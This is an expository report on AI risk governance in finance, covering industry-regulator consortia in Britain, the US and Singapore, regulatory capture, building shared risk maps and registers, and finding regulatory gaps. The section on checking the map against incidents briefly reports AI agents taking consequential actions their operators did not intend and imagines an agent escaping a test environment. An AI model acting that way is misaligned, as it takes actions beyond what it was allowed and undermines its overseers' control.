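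These findings are sensible but general. The minutes of the meetings from May 2025 to June 2026 don't describe any identifiable failure at a firm or test results for a particular product. Members may have been more specific in their working groups. If they weren't, the lack of protection from enforcement is a likely reason.

According to the Bank of England, the chairs said in June 2026 that they would combine the groups' work in a final publication later that year and then begin a second phase. The publication doesn't seem to have appeared by early December, so the minutes are still the main public evidence of what the consortium has produced.

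The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes a narrower forum, launched in July, in which the most important banks and market operators share their experience of using advanced AI for cyber defence. The FCA, the Treasury and the national cyber security agency also take part. The Bank publishes the main themes as articles for practitioners and says these add no new regulatory expectations. Firms may well talk more freely here because they face the same attackers and benefit directly from one another's warnings.

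### The US Treasury's oversight group

The American group produced much more that firms can use. The Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group brought together two existing committees, one of federal and state financial regulators and one of financial companies and their trade associations. It had finished its work when the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* announced six resources for release during February 2026. The Treasury said the group had favoured "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements".

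Only two of the six came out that month. The first was a lexicon of AI terms, which the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presented as a way to fix inconsistent terminology in the sector. It defines terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt injection" so that a bank and its supplier can use them the same way in a contract or an incident report. But according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, the lexicon is optional, doesn't control how anyone interprets a regulation or a contract, and doesn't represent the Treasury's official views.

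The second resource was a risk management framework for financial firms, adapted from the general framework for AI of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. More than 100 financial institutions and government agencies contributed. The US Treasury's announcement quoted the head of the Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial firms and trade associations, who called the framework essential for small and large institutions.

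NIST's framework explains what an organisation should achieve in fairly abstract terms. The financial version adds 230 control objectives, each a specific thing that a firm should be able to do, with examples of controls and of the evidence that would show they work. A firm uses it in three steps:

1. It answers a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption: initial, minimal, evolving or embedded.
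2. It looks up the objectives for its stage in a matrix that links each one to a risk. The number of objectives rises with each stage.
3. It puts controls in place with the help of a guidebook and a reference guide, and records its reasons for leaving anything out.

A small bank that only uses a bought-in chatbot would therefore start with a fraction of the 230. It would still have to keep an inventory of its AI, including the chatbot, AI features hidden in other purchased software and any AI tools staff use without permission. ZwillGen expects many organisations to find this difficult, because purchasing, IT and the business departments each know about only some of the AI in use.

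The industry's coordinating council released the other four resources in March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). They cover attacks on identity checks, AI-assisted fraud, explainability and labels describing data quality. The American Bankers Association, a bank lobby group and the journal's publisher, co-wrote the work on identity and fraud, which included recommendations for policymakers. The bank PNC helped write the paper on data labels, and its chief executive sat on the oversight group.

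None of this creates a legal duty, but ZwillGen expects the framework to become a reference point in supervisory examinations, audits and contract negotiations, even where no regulator adopts it. If that happens, an industry-led document will partly determine what counts as reasonable care. Small banks would benefit from clear expectations they couldn't have worked out alone, though larger banks had more staff to influence what those expectations were.

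### Singapore's Project MindForge

In Singapore, companies wrote practical guidance while the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, prepared its own expectations on the same subject. MAS ran Project MindForge in two phases. The first ended in November 2023 with a framework for the risks of generative AI in banking. Large banks such as DBS, OCBC and HSBC took part, as did Google Cloud and Microsoft.

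The second phase extended the work to insurers and investment firms, and to AI more generally. By then the consortium had 24 members. In March 2026 it produced a toolkit to help financial firms put AI risk management into practice.

In November 2025, MAS opened a consultation on guidelines for AI risk management. It proposed that boards and senior managers oversee AI risk, and that firms keep an inventory of their AI and judge how much each use matters, based on its possible impact, the complexity of the system and how far the firm relies on it. The guidelines would set out what MAS expects, and the toolkit offers ways of meeting those expectations.

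MAS guidelines aren't law, and departing from them isn't an offence. But MAS says it may consider whether a firm follows them when it assesses how risky that firm is, which gives the firm a good reason to comply. This makes the Singaporean arrangement stronger than the American one, where the only basis so far for expecting the framework to influence supervisors is a lawyer's prediction.

| | AI Consortium (UK) | Treasury's oversight group (US) | Project MindForge (Singapore) |
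|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Working groups that members propose and lead | Financial firms and trade bodies, with public agencies | A consortium of 24 firms, working with MAS |
| Who decides | The Bank and the FCA, which need not act on the advice | Each regulator decides whether to use the resources | MAS decides what its guidelines require |
| What binds firms | Nothing | Nothing formally, though examiners may refer to the framework | The toolkit doesn't; the proposed guidelines would count in supervision |

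Singapore's division of labour seems the best of the three. Companies know which controls work in practice, so it makes sense for them to write the manual. MAS sets its expectations separately and consults everyone, including firms outside the consortium. This works only if MAS is willing to ask for something the 24 firms didn't suggest, and a published toolkit makes that a little harder, because firms will already have spent money following it.

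### Developers of the most capable models

Banks can tell a regulator how a language model behaves in their own products, but usually not how its developer trained it or what it did in safety tests. Developers of the most capable models have that information, and they share some of it with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

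In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so a warning from one developer may let the rest fix the fault before anyone exploits it. But the agreement is between companies and gives sector regulators no right to the warnings. Outsiders also can't easily tell how many warnings the members exchange or how quickly.

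Government testing institutes have more direct access to the models. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AISI has similar access. This allows the institutes to check a developer's claims instead of relying on the developer's summary.

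If access is voluntary, however, a developer can withdraw it, which gives the developer some influence over when the institute tests, which version it sees and perhaps how bluntly it reports. The EU has tried to avoid this through Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But the AI Office needs staff to use this power, and it still has unfilled posts.

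The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, would spread some of this information more widely. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

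An alert system needs a definition of a serious incident, someone to receive the alert and a time limit. Without a time limit, a developer could keep its promise by reporting a fault weeks after repairing it, when other companies had already been exposed to the same risk. In June 2026, members of the Bank of England's consortium suggested more standard reporting of AI incidents so that firms could learn from one another's failures.

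### How capture can arise

All these arrangements bring regulators closer to the companies they oversee, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve those companies' interests over the public's. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries often seek regulation and that it mostly operates for their benefit. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, because officials who hear every day from intelligent people in one industry may come to see its problems as the important ones.

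Dependence on company information, which von Knebel warns about, is the most likely route to regulatory capture in AI. If a bank says that nobody can explain how its model reached a decision, a regulator without specialists has to take the bank's word or hire someone else to check. The bank may be right, but it also saves money if the regulator stops asking for explanations.

The Cyber Risk Institute made a public argument of this kind when the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on sound practices for AI. In its *Response to Consultation*, the institute said that firms may be unable to show exactly how an advanced model reaches a decision, and asked the board to rely mainly on governance, testing, monitoring and documentation instead. It also asked the board to cite the framework written for the US Treasury's group, which is linked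 to the institute's own tool for assessing technology risk.

Agenda setting can happen when financial firms help write a voluntary framework, a government department publishes it, and an industry body then recommends it to an international organisation as established practice. Each step is open and may be justified, but together they give one group's view of the problem an early advantage over any alternative.

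The same response also doesn't fit a simple story of capture. The institute urged regulators to treat dependence on a few AI models as a danger to the whole financial system that needs coordinated oversight. It also warned about staff using unapproved AI tools, which reflects poorly on its members. However, overseeing AI suppliers would largely burden companies outside banking, so the first recommendation would burden banks less than it might appear to.

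The British consortium's proposals were similarly mixed. Its explainability group complained that firms often have to class generative AI as high risk under the rules for banks' models, and suggested mitigating factors that would allow lighter treatment in some cases. Other members proposed automatic cut-offs, voluntary reporting and closer comparison between firms, which would all mean more work for their employers.

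Employees of Amazon and Microsoft sit on the consortium while it studies dependence on large AI suppliers. Their knowledge is relevant, but their employers have an interest in the result. The Bank publishes who attends the full meetings, but its minutes don't show who belongs to which working group, so outsiders can't tell whether the suppliers helped write the findings on concentration.

People also move between industry and government, as AISI's recruits from AI developers did, or serve both at once. Harriet Rees, Starling Bank's chief information officer and a consortium member, became a government AI champion for financial services. Neither example shows that anyone acted improperly, and a ban on such moves would leave government with even fewer people who understand the technology.

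Research on the effects of these moves is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that future job prospects were generally associated with tougher enforcement by lawyers at the US securities regulator. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning difficult cases. An AI tester might impress one by finding serious faults, but a tester who hopes to join a particular developer has less reason to embarrass it.

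There is less direct evidence about AI policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and nine mentioned information management. The interviews show which routes of influence experts worry about, but not how often companies succeed.

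Capture is difficult to prove in any field. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that proof requires showing what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry intended the shift. The evidence on the three finance groups falls far short of that standard. The consortium hasn't visibly changed any rule, and the American and Singaporean documents are too recent for anyone to know whether they have weakened or improved supervision. But the conditions for capture can exist long before anyone can prove it, so regulators have good reason to add safeguards now.

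### Which safeguards help

**Civil society seats** would address the most obvious imbalance. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that public interest groups should see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to bring court cases themselves. The consortium offers much less, and even its open invitation brought in no civil society members.

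Money is probably part of the reason. A bank can easily lend the consortium an expert for several days a month, while a consumer charity may have only one person who understands AI. If regulators want people from such charities to attend, they should pay them. One or two representatives would still be heavily outnumbered, but they could at least ask what happens to customers who are turned away because of a faulty model. None of the four working groups took that question as its subject.

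**Disclosure** has fewer drawbacks. The Bank already publishes members' names, employers and a summary of each meeting, usually about two months later. It could also publish the membership of each working group and the interests that members now declare only to the chairs. Neither step would reveal who said what, so the Chatham House Rule could stay. Working groups need permission from the Bank and the FCA to publish their own findings. If permission were the default, outsiders could judge the evidence sooner.

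**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between a regulator and the companies it oversees. US law, for example, makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. This is reasonable for an official who has judged a particular company, but it doesn't suit secondments, where the expert is meant to return to their old employer. It is better to keep seconded experts off any matter that affects that employer. A long waiting period for everyone would also put off the specialists regulators already struggle to recruit.

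**Independent chairs** could help with both capture and companies' reluctance to talk. The Bank and the FCA chair the consortium, which prevents a large bank from controlling the agenda, though members still propose the topics and lead the work. But firms may not want to describe their failures to a chair whose organisation supervises them. A chair independent of both regulators and companies could collect accounts of failures in confidence, remove the names and share the lessons with everyone. Regulators would have to agree which cases were too serious to keep anonymous, and tell companies before they spoke.

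## Building a shared map of AI risks

Once companies and regulators are willing to share what they know, someone has to turn it into a map that all of them can use. Suppose five banks and three regulators want to map the risks of using AI in lending. Each brings its own list, with its own headings and its own way of rating risks, and many of the entries overlap. They can combine the lists in nine steps:

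1. agree what the main terms mean
2. choose a taxonomy
3. collect risks from each organisation
4. merge duplicates
5. trace the causes of each risk
6. rate its likelihood and impact
7. give it an owner
8. record the controls, meaning the measures against it
9. set a date for reviewing the entry

### Agreeing terms and choosing a taxonomy

People often use one word for several different risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "privacy". In some lists it means that a model leaks personal details from its training data, and in others it means freedom from government surveillance. A bank and a regulator could both report a privacy risk but mean unrelated problems.

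A shared map of AI risks needs a definition of "risk". The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), the British government's guidance for public bodies that buy, build or use AI, defines it as "a potential future event that affects your objectives". Taken literally, this would let a bank leave the harm to creditworthy applicants rejected by its model off its list of risks, because the bank loses little by refusing them. A regulator would probably put that harm near the top of its own list. Slattery and colleagues define risk more broadly, as any unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. The map needs a definition this broad, and each entry should state who would suffer the harm.

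The group could write its own taxonomy, but borrowing one saves a lot of argument. Slattery and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched for existing lists of AI risks. They found 74 documents that met their criteria and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They then took an earlier taxonomy, tried sorting the risks into it, and changed the categories until they worked. The MIT taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

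| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Leaking or inferring sensitive information; security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of a shared reality |
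| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits; more inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
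| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from several AI agents interacting |

The search also gave a good reason to combine frameworks. On average, they covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 20. Only 7% mentioned risks from interacting AI agents. A regulator that had adopted a single framework unchanged would probably have missed most of the subdomains.

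Some risks fit more than one category in the taxonomy. A lending model that wrongly refuses more applicants from one ethnic minority, for example, could go under unfair discrimination or unequal performance across groups. Slattery and colleagues accept that some risks span several domains, and they haven't formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks consistently. Before collecting anything, the banks and regulators should each sort the same 20 sample cases and compare results. Where they disagree, they can write a rule, such as filing each risk under its main harm to customers and noting any other category that applies.

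Organisations that already use another scheme will also need a conversion table. The toolkit has nine categories, most of which follow the principles the British government set for AI regulation in 2023, such as fairness, transparency and the chance to contest a decision. These principles describe qualities a system should have, while most of MIT's categories describe harms or their sources. A department's entry under "contestability and redress", for example, has no single match in the MIT taxonomy.

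### Collecting risks and merging duplicates

Each organisation then submits its risks on the same form. The form should ask for an event, its cause and its effect, because analysts can do little with a short label. Slattery and colleagues could sort only 1,506 of their 1,725 entries into domains. The rest lacked enough detail or didn't describe a risk. One framework, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining what could go wrong.

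Writing that a lending model rejects part-time workers who could afford a loan, because few of them appear in its training data, is much more useful than writing "bias in lending". An analyst who reads the fuller description knows which data to check.

The British government is trying to gather information on AI risks from its own departments. Its toolkit includes a workbook in which project teams record risks, ratings and planned actions. It also has a long list of prompt questions, such as whether any variable in the data could stand in for a protected characteristic like ethnicity.

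The Government Digital Service (GDS), which helps departments use technology, encourages each department to keep a central log of AI risks. It wants departments to share these logs with GDS and the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF), which keeps the government's AI risk register. The logs should help the two teams decide which risks deserve closer study.

Sharing risk logs is voluntary, which could distort the map. A careful department may report 40 risks while a careless one with more dangerous systems reports three. CAIRF should therefore treat a short log as a reason to ask questions. The government published the toolkit only in September 2026, so it is too early to know how many departments will share their logs.

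Analysts can merge two entries if they describe the same event with the same cause, but not if they share only an effect. For example, two banks may unfairly refuse applications from part-time workers, one because of thin training data and the other because a supplier changed the model. These entries should stay separate because the banks need different remedies. A merged entry should record how many organisations reported the risk, since a fault that five banks found separately is probably more common than one that a single bank found.

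### Tracing causes

To trace a risk's causes, analysts start from the harmful event and keep asking what led to it until they reach something a person can change. Suppose a bank's model begins refusing part-time workers after an update. The bank didn't retest the model because its supplier never mentioned the update, and the supplier never mentioned it because the contract, which the bank can change, didn't require notice.

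Several risks may share a cause. If the supplier's model also runs a hospital's booking system and a council's benefits chatbot, the missing clause could cause three failures with quite different effects. One standard contract term might then reduce all three risks, which is the best reason to map causes centrally. According to the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, CAIRF is preparing common risk scenarios and mapping their causes.

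Slattery and colleagues offer a separate taxonomy of causes, which classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Of the risks they could classify by timing, 62% occurred after deployment and only 13% before. This may reflect where people have looked more than where faults begin, because outsiders see little of a company's development work.

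The questions are useful prompts, but the answers can leave out most of a causal chain, as Slattery and colleagues partly concede. In the lending example, a manager signed the contract, an engineer updated the model and the model rejected the applicants. An analyst who has to choose "human" or "AI" as the cause will lose information either way, so the register should record the whole chain.

### How rating scores mislead

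Under the toolkit, a team gives each risk a likelihood score and an impact score, both from 1 to 5, and multiplies them. This makes it easy to sort a long list, but it can put risks in the wrong order. Take two risks on a scale where a loss of £10 million counts as moderate:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 2 | 4 |
| Impact score | 5 | 3 |
| Risk score | 10 | 12 |
| Probability of the loss | 5% | 50% |
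| Size of the loss | £1 billion | £10 million |
| Expected loss | £50 million | £5 million |

The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A team that could deal with only one risk would choose B because it has the higher score, even though A's expected loss is ten times as large.

The toolkit's scale would make this mistake worse. It gives any financial loss above £1 million an impact score of 5, so A and B would count as equally damaging. B's 50% probability is on the border between likelihood scores of 3 and 4, so its total would be 15 or 20, compared with 10 for A.

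Very different risks can also get identical scores. In the toolkit, a 4% chance of losing £1 billion scores 5 (1 × 5), and so does an almost certain loss of £9,000 (5 × 1). The expected losses are £40 million and about £9,000.

These errors arise because the scores show only an order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, although multiplying the scores treats it that way. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) shows that when the most damaging risks are also the least likely, such ratings can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI risks probably fit that description.

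Two other features of the toolkit would cause problems on a joint map. Teams may weight their scores according to their own priorities, which is sensible within one department but makes scores from different departments hard to compare. The toolkit's likelihood percentages also have no stated time period. A risk with a 5% chance of occurring each year has about a 40% chance of occurring over ten years, which is enough to raise its likelihood score from 2 to 3.

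The banks and regulators should therefore record their actual estimates: the probability per year, a low and a high figure for the loss, and the number of people affected. They can keep the scores for a rough first sort. Expected loss shouldn't be the only criterion, because a £1 billion loss might destroy a bank that could easily absorb £10 million, and unlawful discrimination matters even when it costs the bank nothing.

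### Asking experts: the MIT Delphi study

Many AI risks have too little history to calculate their probabilities, so experts have to estimate them. One way to collect these estimates is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the others' answers and reasons and may revise their own ratings. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to disagree with a famous professor. The repeated rounds also clear up some disagreements that arise only because people understood a question differently.

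In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method to rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, working in universities, industry, government and civil society. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add reasons. In October, they saw charts of the group's ratings and the anonymous reasons, and could change their answers. The researchers repeated this step in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

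To rate severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. An expert might put 10 points on negligible harm, 20 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. This shows the expert's uncertainty, which a single score would not. The experts did this once assuming that organisations would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

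They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it. For all these questions, they rated only risks they knew something about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations carried on as they were. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. With pragmatic efforts, both fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%. Adding these percentages wouldn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event could belong to several categories. The experts didn't estimate that chance.

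The experts judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Finance was among the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and national security.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the study. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, and those who volunteered may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Almost four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America.

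The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. During a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert who expected fraud losses to keep growing could predict a "catastrophe" without expecting anywhere near a million deaths. In the government's toolkit, a financial loss becomes catastrophic at £1 million, so merging these ratings without checking the scales would produce meaningless results.

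The order of the risks isn't very informative either. Average severity for the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th for severity. The experts agreed much more about extreme cases than moderate ones. For vulnerability, they reached consensus on 81% of the ratings of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those of "moderately vulnerable". Regulators arguably need the most help with moderate cases, because extreme ones, such as the vulnerability of national security to cyberattacks, are already obvious.

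The MIT study's method is more useful for the lending map than its figures. A panel of 30 people from banks, regulators and consumer groups could estimate how often models wrongly refuse applicants, and anonymity might encourage bank staff to be frank. But if the panel members all rely on the same supplier's test results, their agreement adds little evidence. It also matters who designs the questions. A large Australian bank funded the MIT study and reviewed its design, although Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

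### Owners, controls and review dates

A risk's owner is a named person who has to act on it and answer for the result. Some risks on a joint map need two owners. For example, a bank's head of credit can retest the bank's model, but only a regulator can require other banks to look for the same fault.

Organisations can make the wrong person responsible for a risk. The toolkit lists four ways to treat a risk: avoid it, limit it, transfer it to someone better placed to manage it, or accept it. As an example of transfer, it suggests telling users that they rely on an inaccurate system's outputs at their own risk and must check them. But users are rarely better placed than the developer to find a fault, and the Delphi panel gave them at most moderate responsibility. A warning may be useful, but the risk's owner should still be someone who can fix the system.

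Each entry also needs to list the controls already in place and give some evidence that they work, because a sound control can fail in a badly run organisation. The banks could take many of these controls from the US Treasury framework or Singapore's MindForge toolkit.

Britain raised this problem in a United Nations group on vehicle regulation, which has been working on a catalogue of AI risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the British paper of 23 April, lists six organisational risks that Britain proposed adding:

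- insufficient governance of AI safety within the organisation
- poorly defined roles, responsibilities and skills
- too little independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it
- safety processes that deteriorate over time
- poor management of changes to AI components and processes
- poor management of risks from AI suppliers

Any of these can undermine a technical control. A carmaker might test its pedestrian detection thoroughly before launch, then switch to a different camera without repeating the tests. The MIT taxonomy has no obvious place for this kind of failure within a company, since its category for governance failure concerns inadequate regulation and oversight. Slattery and colleagues also left out frameworks written for a single sector, where an engineer would expect to find such details. A joint map can make up for this by recording who tests each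 control, whether the testers are independent of the developers, and which changes should trigger a new test.

The review date matters more for AI than for most technologies. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, cited AI Security Institute tests which found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows more than fivefold in a year, so a rating for AI-assisted hacking could be badly out of date by the time of an annual review. The toolkit suggests reassessing risks after events such as a model update, which is sensible as long as someone tells the owner about the update.

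After all nine steps, an entry on the lending map might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Event and harm | Model refuses part-time workers who could afford a loan |
| Category | Unequal performance across groups; also unfair discrimination |
| Reported by | Three of the five banks |
| Causes | Supplier updates the model without notice; bank doesn't retest it |
| Likelihood | 10–20% a year at each bank |
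| Impact | 200–1,000 applicants; £200,000–£800,000 per bank |
| Owners | Head of credit at each bank; a named supervisor at the FCA |
| Controls | Monthly comparison of refusal rates, checked by a team outside credit |
| Next review | In six months, or after any model update |

### The British government's AI risk register

Britain has had a register of AI risks since 2023, but the public knows little about its contents. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) that autumn to identify and assess AI risks and maintain the register, according to a minister's written answer republished on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The register covers risks to national security, the economy and society.

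In February 2024, the government seemed ready to open its AI risk register to outside groups. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) promised a targeted consultation to make sure the register covered the full range of risks. The register was to become "a single source of truth on AI risks" for regulators, departments and groups outside government. Outside groups would presumably have needed access to the register to use it that way.

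Later that month, the minister Saqib Bhatti told Parliament that the government had committed to publishing the register and would begin a call for evidence in the spring. He added that each entry gives a risk's likelihood and impact. When an MP then asked how many risks the register contained, the ministry gave no number but said publication would "commence from Spring 2024". Both answers are on Parallel Parliament.

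The new government elected in July kept the register but did not fulfil the promise. According to Parallel Parliament, when a member of the House of Lords asked about it that December, the minister Patrick Vallance said only that the government was considering how best to engage the public on its understanding of AI risks. By early December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have published the register.

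Ministers have said that CAIRF finds an owner in government for each risk, according to Parallel Parliament, and that DSIT took charge of measures that cut across departments. CAIRF considers factors such as what models can do, how widely people use them and how far existing measures reduce the risk. In February 2026, the security minister Dan Jarvis confirmed in an answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that the register includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

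The public still can't see the individual entries, their ratings or their owners. It is also unclear how quickly an owner has to act. When an MP asked whether DSIT had set a deadline for dealing with a newly listed risk, Bhatti replied that the right plan depends on the risk and that another department is often responsible, according to Parallel Parliament. That is reasonable, but each owner could still have a deadline suited to the risk.

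The government could publish a version of the AI risk register that lists the categories, broad ratings and responsible departments but leaves out details that might reveal a weakness in the power grid or a company's confidential test results. It already does this for national emergencies with the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The 19 regulators now reporting on AI could then check their own lists against the government's, and companies and researchers could point out what was missing.

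It is also unclear who keeps the register now. In September 2026, the toolkit still described CAIRF as part of DSIT, several weeks after the government had announced that it would abolish the ministry.

### Checking the map against incidents

Experts can disagree for years about how likely a risk is, and incident reports give them something to check their ratings against. For each incident, analysts should ask whether the map already had an entry for it, whether the rating still looks right and whether the listed controls worked. If no entry fits, they need to add one.

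A shared map makes this check much more powerful. Suppose 40 banks each rate a fault as having at most a 5% chance of occurring in a given year. A single bank might wait 20 years to see one case, so it can hardly test its own rating. Together, the 40 banks should expect no more than two cases a year. If seven banks report the fault in one year, the rating is almost certainly too low, unless a shared supplier caused all seven cases. If one did, the map is missing a common cause.

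Events in the summer of 2026 tested how well risk registers cover AI agents. Narayan told Parliament that agents had taken consequential actions their operators hadn't intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself. The operators had typically given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days. Such an incident could fit several of MIT's subdomains, including dangerous capabilities, security weaknesses and AI pursuing its own goals. A register that listed agents only as a source of wrong answers would have missed these incidents.

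Inconsistent definitions weaken this kind of evidence. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly cause harm. If an agent escapes from a test environment and staff stop it before it does any damage, this near miss could show that a control is failing. It is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but the EU's definition may not cover it.

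Companies may also count incidents differently. One bank could report a faulty chatbot update as a single incident, while another could report each of the 300 customers who received a wrong answer. The second bank would look far more dangerous even if its chatbot was no worse. Totals are also hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations or decisions the system handled. A bank that reports no incidents may have excellent controls, or it may not be checking for faults.

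The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the need to define harms and acceptable risks and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. It makes sense to define the harms first, because if the government required reports without agreeing what counts as an incident, it would get more reports but couldn't tell whether incidents had become more common or companies had changed how they counted them.

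## Comparing risks with existing rules to find gaps

Once analysts have a shared risk map, they can compare its entries with existing rules to find gaps. ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* (2024), a policy brief from the University of Cambridge, recommended doing this for Britain as a whole. Regulators could then assign their scarce staff to the gaps, and companies would see more clearly which rules applied to them.

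### Four kinds of gap

The right remedy for a regulatory gap depends on which of four things is missing:

| What is missing | British example | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | An AI companion slowly pushes a user towards intolerant political views | New legislation |
| A regulator with the remit | Employers use software to screen job applicants, and no regulator monitors recruitment as a whole | Giving an existing regulator the job, or creating a backstop regulator |
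| Power to inspect or punish | A regulator can question a company that uses a model but can't demand information from the developer | New statutory powers |
| Staff to use the power | The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had difficulty funding more work on AI | Money, or experts shared with other regulators |

In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, found no regulator clearly responsible for AI in several areas, including recruitment, retail and some government work, such as detecting tax fraud. Data protection and discrimination law apply in these areas, but AWO, a data rights agency that reviewed the law for the institute, found that these laws often fail to protect people or give them an effective remedy. According to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, people who want to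 enforce their rights frequently have to go to court, which is slow and expensive.

Regulators' missing powers are a particular problem with general-purpose models. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that many regulators can examine a technology only after someone sells or uses it. If a fault in one language model affects 50 products, regulators may be able to pursue the 50 companies selling them but not the model's developer, who could fix the fault once for everyone.

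Analysts should also record overlaps, where several rules cover the same risk. Some overlaps only create extra work, as when a bank has to describe the same model to two regulators in different formats. In other cases, the rules conflict. A bank that wants to check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority needs data on applicants' ethnicity, but data protection law restricts how it can use that data. To address this, the 2024 text of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. An overlap can also hide a gap if each regulator assumes that another is dealing with the risk.

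### Working through the comparison

The banks and regulators that mapped lending risks could look for gaps in six steps:

1. List the risks from the shared map, along with their causes, because different rules may apply to each cause.
2. List the rules and powers. For each rule, record who has to obey it, whether it is binding, when it takes effect, who enforces it and what that body can demand or impose.
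3. Match each risk with the rules that bear on it, and cite the exact provision.
4. Grade the match. A risk counts as fully covered only if there is a binding rule in force and a regulator with the remit, powers and staff to apply it.
5. Check the grades with people who apply the rules, such as supervisors, compliance officers and advisers who help customers complain.
6. Name who must act on each gap.

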